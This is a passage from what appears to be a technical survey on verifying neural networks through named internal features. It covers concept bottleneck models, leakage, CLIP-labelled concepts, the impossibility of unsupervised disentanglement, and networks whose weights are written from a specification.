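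By 2026, part of the discussion had turned to world models that AI systems learn for themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and should detect and correct departures from the specification as they go. It cites methods for measuring how far a learned model differs from the environment, which would amount to a conformance test. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, October 2026), a survey of 163 works, is more cautious. It does not discuss the guaranteed-safe proposals by name, but concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. A planner adds to the risk because it searches for actions with good predicted results, and may choose one that looks good only because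 the model is wrong about it. The survey also lists measurements that researchers still need before they can connect a world model's behaviour to the safety of a system in operation.

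## Building networks whose internal features have names

The methods so far take a trained network and try to connect its pixels, activations or estimates to something people can name. Engineers can also build named concepts into the network from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give one layer exactly one unit per concept and train each unit to match human-supplied labels. The layers after it receive only these concept values. The network is then f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept values and f, which here means only the last part of the network, turns those values into an answer.

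Researchers had recognised faces and animals in this way by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. The design is attractive for verification because the inputs of f are high-level, like those of the ACAS Xu networks.

### A property with three concepts

Suppose, as an invented example, that g reports whether an image contains something red (r), something octagonal (o) and the word STOP (t), using 1 for yes and 0 for no. The car brakes if

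B = 2r + 2o + 3t − 3.5

is positive. The property is "if r = 1 and o = 1, then B > 0". Only two of the eight possible inputs to f satisfy the precondition. B is 0.5 without the word and 3.5 with it, so the property holds. Requirements about the absence of something, which are so hard to state with a generator, are just as short. If all three concepts are 0, B is −3.5 and the car does not brake.

Many bottleneck networks pass on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If a score above 0.5 counts as "present", the same property fails, because r = 0.6, o = 0.6 and t = 0 give B = −1.1. The property holds if r and o must both be at least 0.9, but then the proof does not cover a sign that scores 0.8 on each.

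As with a specification network, the proof covers only images that g classifies as red and octagonal, and trying to prove that g is right leads to the same regress. The improvement over a classifier attached to a finished network is that the property is about the quantities the decision depends on, since f has no other source of information.

### The price in accuracy and labels

Koh and colleagues tested the design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also tested it on identifying 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. They trained f and g separately, one after the other, or jointly.

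| Network | Birds misidentified | Typical error in the knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, g first and then f | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, trained separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |

Predicting knee grades through those ten concepts did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grades. The bird concepts leave out some of the information an ordinary network would use, which can also be an advantage. When Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network's error was 62.7 percent and the joint bottleneck's was 48.2 percent.

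Labelling the concepts takes a lot of work. The bird collection needs 1.3 million labels to cover 112 concepts in 11,788 photographs. The labels were also noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote within each species. If most crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. "Black wings" therefore means that a bird belongs to a species usually labelled that way, and it means the same in any formal property that uses the label.

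On test photographs, g got about 3.4 percent of the bird concepts wrong, or nearly four of the 112 per photograph. Linear probes attached to an ordinary network got 9.3 percent wrong, so training for the concepts helps. But engineers have to choose the concepts in advance, and Dankworth and colleagues point out that they may not yet know which ones a requirement will need. A later rule about temporary road signs might need new labels and a retrained network.

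### Concept values that carry other information

Suppose that g scores "red" at 0.93 for fire engines and 0.97 for stop signs. Both scores correctly count as red, so a test of the concept finds no error. But f can use the difference to tell fire engines from stop signs, a problem researchers call leakage, because the score is only supposed to indicate whether the object is red.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a network's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If two equally common species of bird share every concept on the list, someone who knows only the concepts can do no better than guess between them, so a network that does better must be using other information.

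Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts the concept values to improve the final answer as well as to match the labels. Koh and colleagues saw a sign of leakage in a knee network trained with very little weight on the concepts, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

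Leakage makes a proof about f harder to interpret, though the proof remains valid because the verifier checks every permitted value. If f brakes when "red" is 0.97 but not when it is 0.93, nobody can say what the difference means, and a counterexample at 0.93 is not much easier to understand than one made of unnamed activations.

Passing on only 0 or 1 for each concept leaves much less room for extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes the network during training for keeping information about the image that the concept values don't need, and reports much less leakage and higher accuracy. But when the list of concepts is incomplete, preventing leakage makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that a network that decides from the concepts alone can then be substantially worse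 at its task.

Leakage scores can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A property of that design's concept values would therefore constrain its predictions very little.

### Concepts without human labels

To avoid the cost of labelling, many newer designs use a language model to list relevant concepts and CLIP to score how well each one matches an image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found a serious flaw in several of these designs. When they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then with terms from Roman law, the networks still classified more than 85 percent of pictures correctly on a 100-category version of ImageNet.

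The cause is simple algebra. In these designs, one linear layer turns an image's features v into concept values, and another turns those into the answer:

W₂·(W₁·v) = (W₂·W₁)·v

The two layers amount to one linear classifier on v. If v consists of two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are a + b and a − b, the last layer can recover both a and b whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU into the part that computes the concepts, so that the layers no longer collapse into one and the choice of concepts affects accuracy. The concept values are still continuous, however, so they can still leak information.

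Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a network that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. These are the results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, where chance is 1 percent:

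| Concept values | Accuracy | After correcting 50 concepts | After training on shuffled concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, each predicted separately | 62.0% | 64.0% | 1.0% |
| Yes or no, predicted together (Park's design) | 65.5% | 67.5% | 1.0% |
| Continuous CLIP-based scores | 64.8% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

The continuous scores worked just as well when they had no meaning, and correcting them made the answers worse. The other two designs passed both tests. Park's design groups concepts that tend to occur together, so correcting "black crown" also makes "black throat" more likely. This grouping seems to recover the accuracy that a network would otherwise lose by using yes-or-no values, at least on this dataset.

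All three networks used labels from CLIP, however, and "correcting" a concept meant replacing it with CLIP's label. A property about "octagonal" would therefore be about what CLIP labels as octagonal. Park also tested the design on birds, using human labels, and correcting five concepts raised accuracy from about 72 to 96.9 percent. The gain is less impressive because all birds of a species share one list of concepts, so a few correct entries are nearly enough to identify the species.

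Another approach lets training find the features and names them afterwards. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier that serves as a teacher. In each round, it finds the images where the bottleneck differs most from the teacher and adds the feature that best explains the difference. Across six image datasets, it selected an average of 145 features and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. On three of the easier datasets, the bottleneck reached 90 percent of its full accuracy with 27 features or fewer, but it needed 135 for pictures of skin lesions.

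A network can decide from a fairly short list of features with almost no loss of accuracy. But the program selects features that help reproduce the teacher's answers, even when those answers rely on mistaken shortcuts, so it may leave out a feature that a requirement mentions. An automated tool proposes the names, and Stammer and colleagues say a person should still check them. Checking is much more practical for 145 features than for thousands.

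### Why meaningful features need not emerge unaided

Many researchers hoped that suitable training on unlabelled images would produce disentangled features, meaning that each cause of variation, such as an object's position, size or colour, would have its own unit. People would then only have to look at what each unit did and name it.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the learning method and the data. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors that vary continuously. Then infinitely many reversible functions m meet two conditions:

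- m(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z;
- every number in m(z) depends on every number in z, almost everywhere.

If a generator G produces images from factors z, and an invertible function m mixes those factors, then a second generator can take m(z), undo m, and apply G. It produces the same images with the same probabilities, so a method given only the images cannot determine which factors are the real ones. If the method's features match one set of factors, they are entangled with respect to the other.

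The proof works by rotation. Suppose that an object's position p and size s are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees. The turned coordinates are

(p + s)/√2 and (p − s)/√2

They are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but moving the object without resizing it changes both. If the factors have other distributions, the proof transforms each one to follow a bell curve, rotates them together, and then reverses the transformation. Bau and colleagues' rotation of AlexNet's units relied on a similar idea.

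The theorem rules out a guarantee that unlabelled images alone will lead to the right features, but it leaves open the possibility of finding disentangled features in practice. Real images may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, and Locatello and colleagues name several kinds of additional information that could help, such as knowing which images share a factor, seeing how a scene changes over time, or interacting with it. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use labels for the concepts, as a bottleneck does. Entangled features can still be useful. In the example, a linear classifier trained on labelled positions could easily undo the rotation.

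Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels. The theorem applies equally to newer methods that use only unlabelled images.

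### Networks written from a specification

At the opposite extreme, a network can be built without data or training. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn a plain-English description of a task into a short program that sets every weight of a small network. They proved 12 of 15 such networks exactly correct on every input of a stated kind, allowing for the rounding in computer arithmetic. One proof is for a network that checks whether the last digit of a 16-digit card number fits the others, and it covers all 10¹⁶ possible numbers.

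The proofs also exposed faults. A network that calculates the day of the week had one wrong constant, which made every answer wrong by a day until someone corrected it. A network for shortest paths passed every test on up to 200 points, but the proof showed that it fails for distances above 4,096. When the researchers altered single weights, 20,000 random tests missed 42 of the 567 changes that broke a network.

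The 12 tasks include arithmetic, Roman numerals, Sudoku, chess and finding genes in DNA. Their inputs are digits, letters, chess squares and other symbols with a fixed meaning. A thirteenth network calculates income tax, with a proven error of at most $1.90. The other two tasks have no exact answer. One of them, the only task that resembles perception, is to judge which way a pattern of random dots has moved between two images. The written network matched the best possible statistical rule, but that rule has a formula because a known random process generates the dots. None of the tasks uses photographs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that they certify no network for a task that lacks both an exact specification and a formula for the best answer.

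These results support one part of Xie and colleagues' argument, that learning may be unnecessary when someone can state the task completely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the ordinary program is simpler than a network for a rule used on its own. Learning can even be the worse choice. A network of the same design did no better than chance after training on 10.2 million card numbers, though training reached 100 percent on Sudoku. The results do not help with recognizing stop signs in photographs, because that task has no specification.

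Written weights could still be useful in a bottleneck. Engineers could derive the weights of f from the traffic rules, have f certified, and train only g. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list networks that mix learned and exact parts as one possible use of written weights.

### Who chooses the features

Koh and colleagues compare their design to feature engineering, since people specify the intermediate features in both. Dalal and Triggs also wrote the program that computes their features, whereas a network with a bottleneck learns to compute its features in the middle of the network instead of receiving them as input.

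| Design | Who or what chooses the features | How the network gets them | Basis for the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and Triggs's detector | People | Handwritten program | Exact definitions |
| Bottleneck with human labels | People | Learned | Labelled examples |
| Bottleneck with CLIP labels | Usually a language model | Learned | CLIP's scores |
| AnyBottle | Training | Learned | Inspection afterwards |
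| Written network | A language model, from the specification | Written weights | The specification |

A network with a human-labelled bottleneck isn't free to discover features that nobody listed, but it can still learn what a listed feature looks like in different light and from different angles. This may be a good trade-off for stop signs, because regulations already fix their shape, colour and lettering. It is much riskier for pedestrians. If the list contains only a head, a torso, arms and legs, as in Salay and Czarnecki's formula, the network has no unit for a wheelchair. When a wheelchair user's legs are hidden, the network can recognise the person as a pedestrian only if the remaining concepts are enough, or if information about the wheelchair leaks through one of them.
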